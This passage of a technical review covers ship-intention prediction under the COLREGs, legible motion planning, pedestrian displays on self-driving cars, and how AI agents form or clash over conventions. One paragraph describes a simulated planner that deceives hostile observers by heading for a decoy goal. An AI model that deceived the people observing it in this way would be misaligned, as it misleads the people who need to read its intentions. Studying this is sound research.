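If B's program acts once the probability drops below one half, B holds its course at 12 minutes and turns at 8. The ships are then 2.8 miles apart, and if B alone turns 60° to starboard, they pass about 1.4 miles apart.

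There is still about a one in four chance that A is about to turn, so B should choose a manoeuvre that works whether or not A does. If both ships turn 60° to starboard at 8 minutes, they pass 2.4 miles apart, but if B turns to port, it cancels A's turn. Rule 17 already discourages turning to port, and this risk is a reason to avoid it even when B is fairly sure that A will do nothing.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Mahipala and colleagues start with a probability of 0.98 that a crew mean to follow the rules when they manoeuvre. If B's program started with the same probability that A would give way, the same observations would lower it to 0.63 after 8 minutes, and B would still be waiting. The algorithms that the researchers describe for analysing AIS records extract times and distances, but not how many crews intend to comply.

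Their figure for ample time has the opposite effect. With a distribution centred on 42 minutes, only about 4 per cent of crews would count 12 minutes or less as ample. Using 0.04 instead of 0.3 in the example would lower the probability that A will give way to just under 0.3 at 12 minutes, so B would turn four minutes sooner. The 42-minute figure may well be too high, because the printed algorithm measures time from the start of each recorded track to the closest approach, and a crew may hold their course for much of that time before turning.

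A program that expects ships in a fjord to give way as early as they would on the open sea could conclude that an ordinary ship was refusing to give way, turn unnecessarily, and confuse a crew who were about to act. Rothmund and colleagues (2022) reduce this risk by adjusting the starting probabilities to the location and the relative size of the ships.

*Improving stand-on ship's situational awareness* (Du, Goerlandt and colleagues, 2020) presents a method to help a stand-on crew decide when to act. It estimates which courses and speeds the give-way ship can still reach, given how well it manoeuvres, and checks whether a collision threatens. This matters because a crew that intends to give way may no longer have the room, which an estimate of intentions alone would miss. Du and colleagues tested the method only in simulated encounters.

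### Tests on recorded encounters and at sea

*Validation of ship intention model for maritime collision avoidance control* (Rothmund, Haugen and colleagues, 2023) tested the original network on real encounters from AIS records. The network could distinguish a ship that failed to give way from one that gave way in the wrong direction, and from an encounter in which the wrong ship gave way. Each failure calls for a different response from the other ship. The network had more trouble recognising when an encounter had begun.

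The 2025 version avoids that problem by taking as given when the encounter starts and that there is a risk of collision. Mahipala and colleagues replayed three encounters from Norwegian waters. In the first, two ships met head-on, and one turned to port towards its next waypoint instead of giving way to starboard. Two minutes into the replay, that ship's movements were consistent with either avoiding a collision or following its route. A minute later, after the ship had turned sharply to port, the program put the probability of a correct avoiding manoeuvre at zero and gave more weight to the tracks that led to the waypoint.

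In the second encounter, in a confined channel, the program gave no weight to two tracks that would have avoided the other ship but led towards shallow water. A forecast based only on the COLREGs would have allowed both. In the third, a fjord crossing, the program took about seven minutes to settle on navigation as the only explanation for the ship's movements.

These replays show that the program can revise its conclusions sensibly, but they are weak evidence of how well it predicts. The researchers chose each ship's waypoint by looking at the AIS data, which gave the program a hint about where the ship would go. They also took the encounters from the same dataset that supplied the program's settings, and they didn't compare its errors with those of a straight-line forecast. A fairer test would use waypoints available at the time and count how often the program identified a turn before it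 began.

Engineers have also used the network to steer a vessel. Tengesdal's doctoral thesis, *Risk-based Traffic Rules Compliant Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Ships* (2022), describes full-scale experiments that combined the network with a planner. The planner considers several manoeuvres each nearby ship might make, weighs them by probability, and chooses a course for its own ship that keeps the collision risk low. Tengesdal concluded from the experiments that the method is viable, but called tuning it for different waters and traffic "highly non-trivial". The small example was sensitive to its starting numbers, which suggests why tuning is difficult.

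*Intention-aware prediction for collaborative collision avoidance in manned-unmanned mixed maritime traffic* (Mahipala, Tran and colleagues, 2026) uses the network to stand in for a crewed ship in a system designed for autonomous ships that coordinate their plans. The crewed ship needs no new equipment, because the autonomous one predicts its response. So far the researchers have tested this only in simulation, without a real crew that might act in ways the program doesn't predict.

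### Planning for both vessels at once

The network treats the other crew's intentions as fixed during an encounter. In practice, the other crew may react to what own ship does. A planner can allow for this by choosing own ship's manoeuvre and predicting the other vessel's response in the same calculation.

Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways*, built such a planner for Amsterdam's canals. When two boats meet, each boat's computer generates 1,000 possible sequences of engine commands for itself and 1,000 for the other boat, covering the next ten seconds. It discards those that would hit a wall and combines the rest into joint plans. Each joint plan has a cost S, which rises if either boat makes poor progress, if the boats collide, or if either breaks the rule for head-on meetings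 or crossings. The computer then averages the plans, giving each a weight proportional to

exp(−(S − S_min)/λ)

where S_min is the lowest cost found and λ determines how strongly the cheapest plans dominate. The boat carries out only the first step of its own part, and its computer repeats the calculation ten times a second. The possible commands always include braking and going slowly, so the computer considers yielding even if it had planned to go first.

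The researchers compared this with a version in which each boat expects the others to hold their course and speed:

| Simulated encounter | Runs | Joint planning without communication | Others expected to hold course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boats, head-on | 100 | No failures | 2 deadlocks, 6 collisions |
| Two boats, crossing | 100 | No failures | 2 collisions |
| Four boats, three places | 60 | No failures | 5 deadlocks, 13 collisions |

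Joint planning was clearly better, and its advantage grew with the number of boats. The paper's headline figure of 780 simulated runs without a collision or deadlock combines 260 runs from each of three versions of the planner. In one version, a single computer planned for every boat, and in another, the boats told each other their goals. Only in the third version, whose 260 runs are the ones in the table, did the boats have to estimate each other's goals.

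For that estimate, the planner still projects each boat's current motion in a straight line. This worked well for two boats, but less well when four were manoeuvring in a narrow canal. On the Herengracht, the average journey took 56 seconds without communication, compared with 41 when the boats shared their goals.

Trevisan and colleagues also tested two 90-centimetre boats on a lake in Delft. The boats exchanged their positions and velocities by WiFi, but not their goals or plans. They met ten times head-on and ten times crossing, without colliding or breaking the rules. Even if these trials were a fair sample of such meetings, twenty are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as about one in seven.

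The more serious limitation is that both boats ran the same planner, so its assumption that every vessel minimises the same cost function was true in these trials. In one head-on meeting, each boat planned half of the avoiding manoeuvre and predicted that the other would do the rest. A boat with different software might have planned to do all of it, or none. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how the planner would perform around vessels that plan differently. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) makes a similar criticism of earlier work that assumed all other vessels behave alike.

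In earlier simulations by members of the same group, the planner stopped for a human-piloted vessel that ignored the rules, then continued once that vessel had passed. Stopping is a good fallback for a 15-kilogram boat, but not for a large ship at short range. A stronger test would pair the planner with another team's software, or with skippers who don't know how it works.

### When each vessel waits for the other

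In the version of the canal planner that expected other boats to hold their course, each boat that predicted a collision tried to prevent it alone. In about a quarter of the head-on runs, both boats turned left, against the rule. In most of the crossings, the boat with the right of way slowed down and the other crossed ahead of it. Both boats had the same information, but each predicted wrongly because the other was making the same prediction and acting on it.

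Programs that expect the other vessel to give way can fail in the opposite way. Near the boundary between overtaking and crossing, a fast ship's program may classify the encounter as crossing and the slower ship's program as overtaking, so both ships hold their course. Each program then expects the other ship to give way a little later. If both use the invented numbers from the earlier example, the probability each assigns to the other giving way falls to 0.74 at 12 minutes and 0.24 at 8, and both programs act at the same moment.

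If two ships on a collision course slow down by the same proportion, their relative velocity shrinks but keeps its direction, so they will still collide, only later. The program steering each ship may then take the other ship's loss of speed as a sign that it is giving way, and speed up again.

Better prediction doesn't necessarily break this symmetry, since two identical programs with identical evidence will keep reaching the same conclusion at the same time. The COLREGs break it by giving the ships different roles, so that one acts early while the other waits. When the roles are in doubt, the network can still help by identifying encounters that are prone to misunderstanding. If the fast ship's program finds a substantial chance that the slower ship's crew think they are being overtaken, it should treat its own role as doubtful. Rule 13(c) then requires the fast ship to keep clear, and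 it can turn well before either program stops waiting for the other ship to act.

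## Choosing motion that an observer can read

A ship can make its intentions easier to infer by choosing a manoeuvre that fits only one explanation. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) developed the mathematics of this for robots that work beside people. Applied to ships, their mathematics shows how much more another crew can infer from a large turn than from a small one, and what the turning ship gives up for the extra clarity.

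### Two opposite inferences

The most predictable path maximises P(path | goal), the probability of the path given the goal, whereas the most legible path maximises P(goal | path so far).

To calculate either probability, a planner needs a model of the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that people expect a robot to act efficiently. A path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost C, such as its length, goes up:

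P(path) ∝ exp(−C(path))

The cheapest path to the goal is therefore the most predictable one. Once the robot has moved from its start S to a point Q, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possible goal G:

P(G | path from S to Q) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S to Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q, and P(G) is the probability, before the robot moved, that G was its goal. The formula compares the cost of reaching G by way of the observed path with the cost of going there directly. If the observed path is a wasteful way to reach G, G is probably not the goal.

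The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G* over the whole movement, which lasts for a time T, and gives earlier moments more weight:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

Suppose two objects lie 40 cm ahead of a robot hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right, and the hand is reaching for the right-hand one. An observer initially thinks both goals are equally likely, and considers a path less likely by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each extra 10 cm of travel. When the hand is halfway along the straight path, the observer is only 61 per cent confident that it is reaching for the right-hand object. If the hand instead moves further right at first, so that it is directly in front of the object with 20 cm left to travel, the observer is 70 per cent confident at that point. This detour makes the motion more legible. It also makes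 the motion less predictable, because the path is 1.1 cm longer and an observer who already knew the goal would consider it about 11 per cent less likely than the straight one.

The two aims don't always conflict. If a third object stood between the other two, the straight path to it would also be the most legible, because curving to either side would suggest one of its neighbours.

### Testing the formulas on people

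Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated from 1 to 7 how well it matched. On average, they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher than the legible one. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal, and faster correct answers scored higher. Their mean score was 6.75 for the legible path and 5.73 for the predictable one, while random guessing would have scored 2.5.

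Both differences support the theory, but the type of path explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in either measure. For HERB, the supposedly predictable path did not match expectations any better. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The planner's cost function has to resemble the observer's for its motion to be predictable, but these observers did not share a cost function.

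### How far a ship should turn

In the crossing of ships A and B, A turns when they are 7.1 miles apart and 20 minutes from colliding. Suppose B's officer at first thinks A is equally likely to be heading for either of two points, one 5 miles ahead on its old course and the other 5 miles away on a course 33° further to starboard. The second course would take A clear of B by 2 miles, the Nautical Institute's guideline for the open sea. Suppose also that each extra tenth of a mile makes a path less likely by a factor of e, about 2.7.

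The table shows the officer's belief that A is giving way. The last column gives the extra distance A travels if it stays on its new course for 20 minutes and then heads for a point 20 miles north of where it turned. The figures leave out the time A takes to turn.

| A's turn | Belief after 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 4 minutes | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10°** | 46% | 41% | 31% | 0.1 miles |
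| **33°** | 60% | 71% | 88% | 1.0 miles |
| **60°** | 73% | 89% | 99% | 3.0 miles |

The 60° turn makes the officer as sure after two minutes as the 33° turn does after four, but it adds another 2 miles to A's route, or 8 minutes at 15 knots. The 10° turn makes him less sure that A is giving way, because it is closer to A's old course than to the course he expects from a ship giving way. A has to turn more than 16.5° to make him more sure.

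That result depends on which explanations the officer considers. Most of the crossing ships that Hagen and colleagues studied off Norway turned between 5° and 30°, so an officer in those waters might expect a small turn. But a 10° turn would raise his belief to only 55 per cent after four minutes, even if he expected exactly that turn, because the old and new tracks separate slowly.

Rule 8(b), which requires a manoeuvre to be readily apparent to another vessel, works as a minimum legibility requirement. A planner can still look for the cheapest safe path, but only among those that another crew could read in time:

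minimise C(path), subject to P(giving way | start of path) ≥ p

If "readily apparent" meant 80 per cent belief within two minutes, A would have to turn about 43°, which is 10° more than it needs for a 2-mile passing distance and adds another 0.7 miles to its route. Without such a rule, A's owner might choose the smaller turn, because A travels the extra distance while much of the benefit goes to B, whose crew can hold their course with less worry.

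### Exaggeration that confuses people

The legibility score doesn't limit how far an agent should exaggerate. In the ship example, the turn that raises the officer's belief fastest is 106.5°, which would take A slightly back the way it came. B's officer might well suspect a steering failure. The formula doesn't account for this possibility because C(S to Q), the cost of the path so far, is the same for every goal and cancels out. The model's observer therefore never concludes that the agent is doing something else, however much distance it wastes.

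*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore maximised legibility only among paths whose cost stayed below a limit, β. In the 2014 paper, Dragan and Srinivasa tested seven values of β with a moving dot and collected 297 usable responses. Legibility rose until β reached 40 and then stopped improving. Most participants who saw the most exaggerated path, with β at 320, either guessed at once or waited until the end, so the researchers ran a second study in which 90 people saw only the first half of a path. These participants were more confident and more often right at 40 than at either extreme. At 320, they were more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal.

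A limit of this kind complements Rule 8(b), which sets a minimum for legibility but no maximum for exaggeration. The same trade-off arises in planning tasks other than movement. According to *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), a planner can make a plan arbitrarily legible by making it less efficient, and almost always has to balance legibility against efficiency.

### Showing a destination or a passing side

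A planner must also choose which intention to show. B's officer doesn't need to know A's next port, only whether A will pass ahead or astern. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) tested this distinction in a corridor 2 metres wide. Each of 45 people repeatedly walked towards a wheeled robot, which used a different program in each of five trials.

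The researchers counted a conflict as resolved once the DCPA of the person and the robot had risen above 0.8 metres and stayed there. They also estimated how much of the avoidance was due to the robot:

| What the robot's motion emphasised | Conflict resolved before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| The passing side already emerging between robot and person | 1.63 s | 23% |
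| A passing side chosen at random | 1.22 s | 18% |
| The side the person seemed less likely to choose | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Nothing in particular | 0.28 s | 14% |
| The robot's destination | 0.08 s | 9% |

The robot could show its destination by driving straight down the corridor. That path was both predictable and legible in the original sense, but people still didn't know which side to pass on. They also rated this robot less competent than the two that adapted their passing side.

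The times reflect more than understanding, because a robot that moves aside increases the DCPA even if nobody notices. When people were asked how quickly they could tell where the robot was going, their answers didn't differ significantly between programs. But people did most of the avoiding in every trial, and they changed speed less abruptly around the robots that showed a passing side, which suggests that showing a side helped them.

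The corridor also had an informal convention, with 69 per cent of encounters ending on the same side. The robot that chose its side at random followed this convention only about half the time, but it still resolved conflicts almost a second earlier than the robot that emphasised nothing. Early, clear movement can therefore help even when it goes against local habit. But this robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, so people had time to adjust. If a ship turned the unexpected way, another crew might not have enough time.

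Goyal and colleagues then had 45 other people do a listening test on a phone while they walked. Conflicts still ended earlier with the two adaptive robots (2.35 and 1.78 seconds before the closest approach) than with the robot that showed nothing (0.81 seconds). The distracted people's ratings no longer differed significantly between the robots. They may have responded to the motion without thinking much about it, which would be useful when an officer on watch is busy.

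### Several observers, some of them hostile

The original theory assumes one observer who sees the whole path. Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, simulated observers who each see only part of an area. A path designed for someone who could see everything swung out of one observer's view and scored 0.333 for legibility to that observer. A path planned around what the observer could see scored 0.452, but a straight path scored 0.440, so most of the improvement came from staying in view.

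Ships face a similar limit, since another crew may be too far away to see the sidelights. When several vessels are nearby, a turn that one crew reads easily may alarm another. Legible behaviour can still help a group whose members share a goal. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) reports experiments in which teams of artificial agents collaborated more efficiently when their members could act legibly.

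An agent can also use the observer model to deceive. Yammanuru and colleagues had their planner make a false goal look likely to hostile observers while keeping the real one clear to friendly observers. In one test, the possible goals lay in opposite directions, and the agent first headed for a decoy. For several steps the observer was almost certain the decoy was the real goal, and it identified the right one only at about step 30 of 40. When a friendly and a hostile observer watched the same area, the planner had to compromise, and the path was less legible to the friendly observer than a straight line would have been. The simulations assume that the agent knows where every observer is and what each one wants, and that hostile observers never learn to recognise the trick.

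An opponent can exploit an honest agent too. If A clearly shows that it will keep clear, B's master knows he can hold his course. In a crossing he should do that anyway, so A loses nothing it was entitled to. But in a head-on meeting both ships should turn, and if A turns early, B's master can leave the whole detour to A. In the corridor, the robots that showed a passing side did more of the avoiding than the other two, although nobody was trying to exploit them. Fixed roles limit this disadvantage because a ship has to give way only in some encounters.

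A large turn is also hard to fake. If A turned 60° and went back to its old course four minutes later, the ships would still pass almost a mile apart. By the time the turn has convinced B's officer that A is giving way, A has already done much of what is needed to keep clear. A text or a light on a display can signal the same intention without any change in the ship's motion.

### Displays for people supervising a ship

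Most work on making autonomous ships easier to understand is for the people supervising them. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies and concentrated on remote operators. They note that opaque software also makes a ship's actions hard for nearby seafarers to predict, but the displays they recommend are mainly for the operator.

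*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, presents a design that gives a ship's supervisor information the crews of other ships lack. The simplest version shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and the letters "GW" for "give way". More detailed versions add the vessels the program classifies as dangerous, the room available for manoeuvring and the state of the sensors. In the paper's example, the ship is about to turn 12° to starboard in a head-on meeting. The supervisor can read this at a glance, but the other crew see only a turn well below the 30° that Woerner and colleagues treat as noticeable. Sending the planned track to the other ship by route exchange would give its crew the same information.

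In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) added explanations that compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative. Their planner gives each possible manoeuvre a total cost, which combines separate costs for factors such as collision risk, breaking the COLREGs and leaving the planned course. The program finds the cost on which the chosen manoeuvre most outperforms the alternative and describes it in a short sentence. For collision risk, the sentence gives the closest distance to the other vessel.

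Four experienced deck officers watched four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the program's manoeuvre. They found the comparisons useful for understanding the program's reasoning, especially with several vessels nearby, but they also had more text to process. In a simple encounter, one officer mostly ignored the text because the planned track was clear enough.

Three of the four officers rejected the manoeuvre in an encounter with two oncoming vessels. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose an alternative that broke one of the COLREGs. They couldn't have learned from a better explanation of their own ship's plan whether the other crews would agree to that alternative. The study is too small to show how often officers would do this, and the participants could pause the video to think, which they couldn't do on a real bridge.

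### Displays and motion on the road

Makers of self-driving cars have tried putting displays for pedestrians, such as light strips and short texts, on the outside of the car. Researchers call these displays external human-machine interfaces. They would be worth adding if people learned more from them than from the car's movement.

Pedestrians decide whether to cross mostly from a car's speed, distance and rolling motion, according to earlier research cited in *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026). External displays shorten a crossing by only about a second, which may not justify their cost. The paper therefore uses ordinary braking, including the car's slight backward movement as it stops, as the baseline for judging displays.

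Pedestrians sometimes say they rely more on a car's signals than on its motion. In *Towards Inclusive External Human-Machine Interface* (2026), a study of deaf and hard-of-hearing people, 24 participants reported relying mainly on the car's visual or sound signals, and only 3 on its motion alone. But people who know that a car has a special display will look at it. In *eHMI for All* (2026), the instructions told participants that a light strip would blink when the car intended to let them cross. Pedestrians on a real street would have to learn that code, and it might differ between manufacturers.

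Displays can also mislead people when there are several cars. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual street with self-driving cars in two lanes. Some cars had no display, some displayed what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), and others displayed an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). In every trial, only the cars in one lane yielded.

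The displays increased people's mental load and could distract them. The misleading signals came mainly from yielding cars in the far lane, and they could encourage someone to step in front of a car in the near lane that wasn't stopping. Instructions caused more of these misjudgements than descriptions, but descriptions took more attention to read. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the dangerous lane and waiting, so their results don't show how many would have been hit.

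These studies don't show that displays help people more than a car's motion does. A display can add information while a car is slowing down, but pedestrians still have to check that it and the other cars are actually stopping. The whistle signals for turning at sea avoid one of the problems that Ye and colleagues found, because they don't tell anyone else to proceed. But a new light meaning "I am giving way" would have the same weakness as the word "Walk" on a car. If two other vessels were nearby, each crew could see the light and assume it was meant for them.

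## How AI agents acquire conventions, and why strangers' conventions clash

A light that means "I am giving way" helps only an observer who knows the code. Ships' crews learn the code from the COLREGs, but many AI agents develop their own by practising with copies of themselves. These codes often fail with a partner that trained separately. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also pick up conventions from human writing. This gives separately trained models more in common, but human writing often contains several conventions for the same situation.

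### Codes that only copies understand

In self-play, an agent trains only against or alongside copies of itself. This method has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. In games like these, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an optimal strategy is safe whichever optimal strategy the opponent uses. But in a cooperative game, two strategies can be useless together even if each works perfectly with a copy of itself.

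*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. A mismatch scores nothing. A self-play agent controls both players, so it settles on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and scores 1 every time. An agent trained elsewhere may settle on the seventh. Each has a convention in Lewis's sense among its own copies, but together they score 0. Over many such pairs, the agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

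More practice wouldn't help, because each agent already gets a perfect score in training. The tenth lever is the only one that strangers could both pick out, but agents trained by self-play never choose it because its reward is smaller.

### Training with shuffled labels

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method called Other-Play, which stops an agent from relying on arbitrary choices. The designer first lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways of relabelling it that leave its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. The agent then trains with a copy whose labels the program shuffles at random, and maximises

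average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here J is the expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, and φ is a random relabelling.

If the agent always chooses the fourth lever, its shuffled partner is equally likely to choose any of the nine, so the average score is 1/9. Shuffling never moves the tenth lever, so always choosing that one scores 0.9. An agent that chooses the tenth lever with probability q, and otherwise one of the nine, averages

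0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9

This is highest when q = 1, so two agents that train separately in this way both choose the tenth lever. They score a tenth of a point less than in self-play, but they can work with each other.

Other-Play needs the game itself to distinguish one option from the others. In an end-on meeting, nothing distinguishes a left turn from a right turn, so if both ships have to turn, Other-Play gives them an even chance of choosing compatible turns. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that can swerve right, swerve left or slow down to avoid each other. Slowing down stays the same when left and right are swapped, so Other-Play would favour it if it worked better than choosing a direction at random. A large ship at close range can't slow down in time, so its master needs a rule from outside the game.

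### Hanabi and the limits of training alike

Zero-shot coordination is cooperation between agents that have not trained together or made any prior agreement. Researchers have often tested it with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The players try to play cards of five colours in the right order and can score at most 25 points. A hint points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number, but agents can also give hints a private meaning. One self-play agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but a separately trained agent took it to mean "play your second card".

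The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them during training. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods. Two of the methods added a task in which the agent predicted whether each card was playable or safe to discard, which encouraged it to rely on what hints literally showed:

| Training method | Average score with itself | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
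| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely reduced agents' performance with copies of themselves and greatly improved it with strangers. But it removes only the arbitrary choices that the designer has listed. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", and that code stays the same however the colours are reshuffled.

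Twenty people recruited from a board game club also each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random starting point of their training, so its score with agents of the same design was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

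Off-belief learning, introduced in 2021, removes private meanings more thoroughly. In its basic form, the agent interprets its partner's past moves as though the partner had chosen them at random. The agent then learns from a hint of "blue" only which cards are blue. An officer who reasoned this way would learn from one short blast that a ship was nearby, but not that it was turning to starboard.

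This makes agents compatible with others trained in the same way, but according to *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), such methods fail with partners that use specialised conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues found that agents trained by off-belief learning scored 23.76 with separately trained agents of the same kind, but only 5.19 with Will-Hanabi, a bot that follows conventions used by human players. Agents trained by a newer method, which encourages more random behaviour during training, scored 24.43 with their own kind and 4.41 with the bot.

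### Zero-shot coordination in 2026

In the game Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. A 2025 version, Overcooked V2, includes kitchens where the partners have to form a convention while they play. Older training methods did badly in these kitchens, but Chirra and colleagues found that general-purpose language models could write programs that did well.

They gave each model the rules and up to two hours to write a program, test it and revise it. The model could test the program only with a copy of itself, but its instructions were to produce one that would work with independently written partners. The researchers ran each model six times with differently worded instructions, and no run had access to another's work. The finished programs then played without further help from the model. These are the average scores in two kitchens that require a convention to form during play:

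| | Simple kitchen: with itself | With separately produced partners | Wide kitchen: with itself | With separately produced partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 | 194 | −30 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 | 175 | −11 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 161 | 155 | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 174 | 172 | 231 | 218 |

The partners in this table came from the same method or model. Programs written by models from different developers also worked together, and the best pair combined programs by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In every kitchen tested, and in a card game called Yokai, mixed pairs outscored the best earlier result for partners from separate runs of a single training method.

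The models might have remembered solutions from their training data, but this is unlikely to explain all of the results. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, but its programs still beat all the older methods. The programs also remained compatible in two new kitchens the researchers designed.

The instructions mattered as well as the models' ability. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that would score highest when paired with a copy, more capable models wrote programs that scored higher with copies, but whose scores dropped more when paired with a stranger. A capable model can evidently produce better conventions for working with copies or for working with strangers, depending on what its developer asks for.

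Researchers have also kept improving reinforcement learning for this problem. Kang, Lee and colleagues block off parts of the game during training so that the agent meets many kinds of imperfect partner (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026). Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues train agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects, which gives the agents something in common as well as removing arbitrary codes (*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, 2026). Yang, Jeong and colleagues address partners who are sometimes out of view (*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, 2026). The Kang and Yang groups both report good results with human partners.

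### Conventions that form among language models

Agents can also develop a convention after deployment, by reacting to each other. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied this with a naming game. In most experiments, 24 copies of one language model met in random pairs. Both agents in a pair chose a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five games, but its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

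Every population settled on a single letter. With three of the four models tested, this took at most about 15 rounds of play across the population. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters. Agents usually kept a letter that had just worked and switched after a failure, but none was trying to create a common convention.

The populations favoured one letter over an equivalent one, even when agents showed no initial preference. In a version of the game with only Q and M, copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 initially chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with no preference, yet all 40 populations settled on M. The bias appeared by the third game. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters reversed, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.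 A developer who tested a single agent with no history would have missed this bias.

The evidence for such a bias is weaker for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose populations chose M in 26 runs and Q in 14. Forty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in twelve.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. The table calls the letter that populations tended to choose "stronger":

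| Model | Population | To replace the weaker letter | To replace the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

The zero means Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without outside pressure. Earlier laboratory experiments with people found a threshold of about 25 per cent.

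A simple model shows how a minority can succeed. Suppose each ordinary agent copies whichever letter most of its last five partners used. If a share x of all agents use the new letter, the chance that an agent has met it at least three times in five is

f(x) = 10x³(1 − x)² + 5x⁴(1 − x) + x⁵

If a share c of the population always uses the new letter, that letter's next share is c + (1 − c)f(x). With c at 10 per cent, the new letter stalls at about 11 per cent, but with c at 20 per cent, it spreads until almost everyone uses it. The tipping point is a c of about one in six. Agents with a short memory can abandon a convention that most of the population still follows, because a few unusual encounters are enough to make them switch.

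This would be a serious weakness in traffic, where half the ships might change sides before the rest. The experiments are weaker evidence about agents from different developers, because every population consisted of copies of one model. The Llama 3 result is also based on only three runs, with a shorter memory than in the other experiments.

### Driving rules from two countries

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, tested what happens when two agents start out with different conventions. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on driving rules. One copy learned a US rule to move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule to move left. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers checked them by hand.

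In each simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. A version of GPT-4 that can process images described the scene to both driving models, and each driving model then chose an action, such as moving to the right lane. The researchers counted a failure if the two choices conflicted and blocked the ambulance. The specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies without the extra training failed in 2 of 40.

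Each specialised model could have been a competent driver among others trained on the same rules, and the danger came from combining models trained on different rules. However, the comparison lacks a pair trained on the *same* country's rules, so we can't tell how many failures came from the clash and how many from the extra training. The researchers also acknowledge that their simple experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous control, so the 77.5 per cent isn't an estimate of how often real cars would fail.

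A more realistic driving simulation shows the same kind of error. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a driving program trained in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and moved to Boston, where it keeps right. One car stayed on the left and hit an oncoming car after 3.6 seconds. After further training for the new city, all four cars in the same scene kept right and reached their goals.

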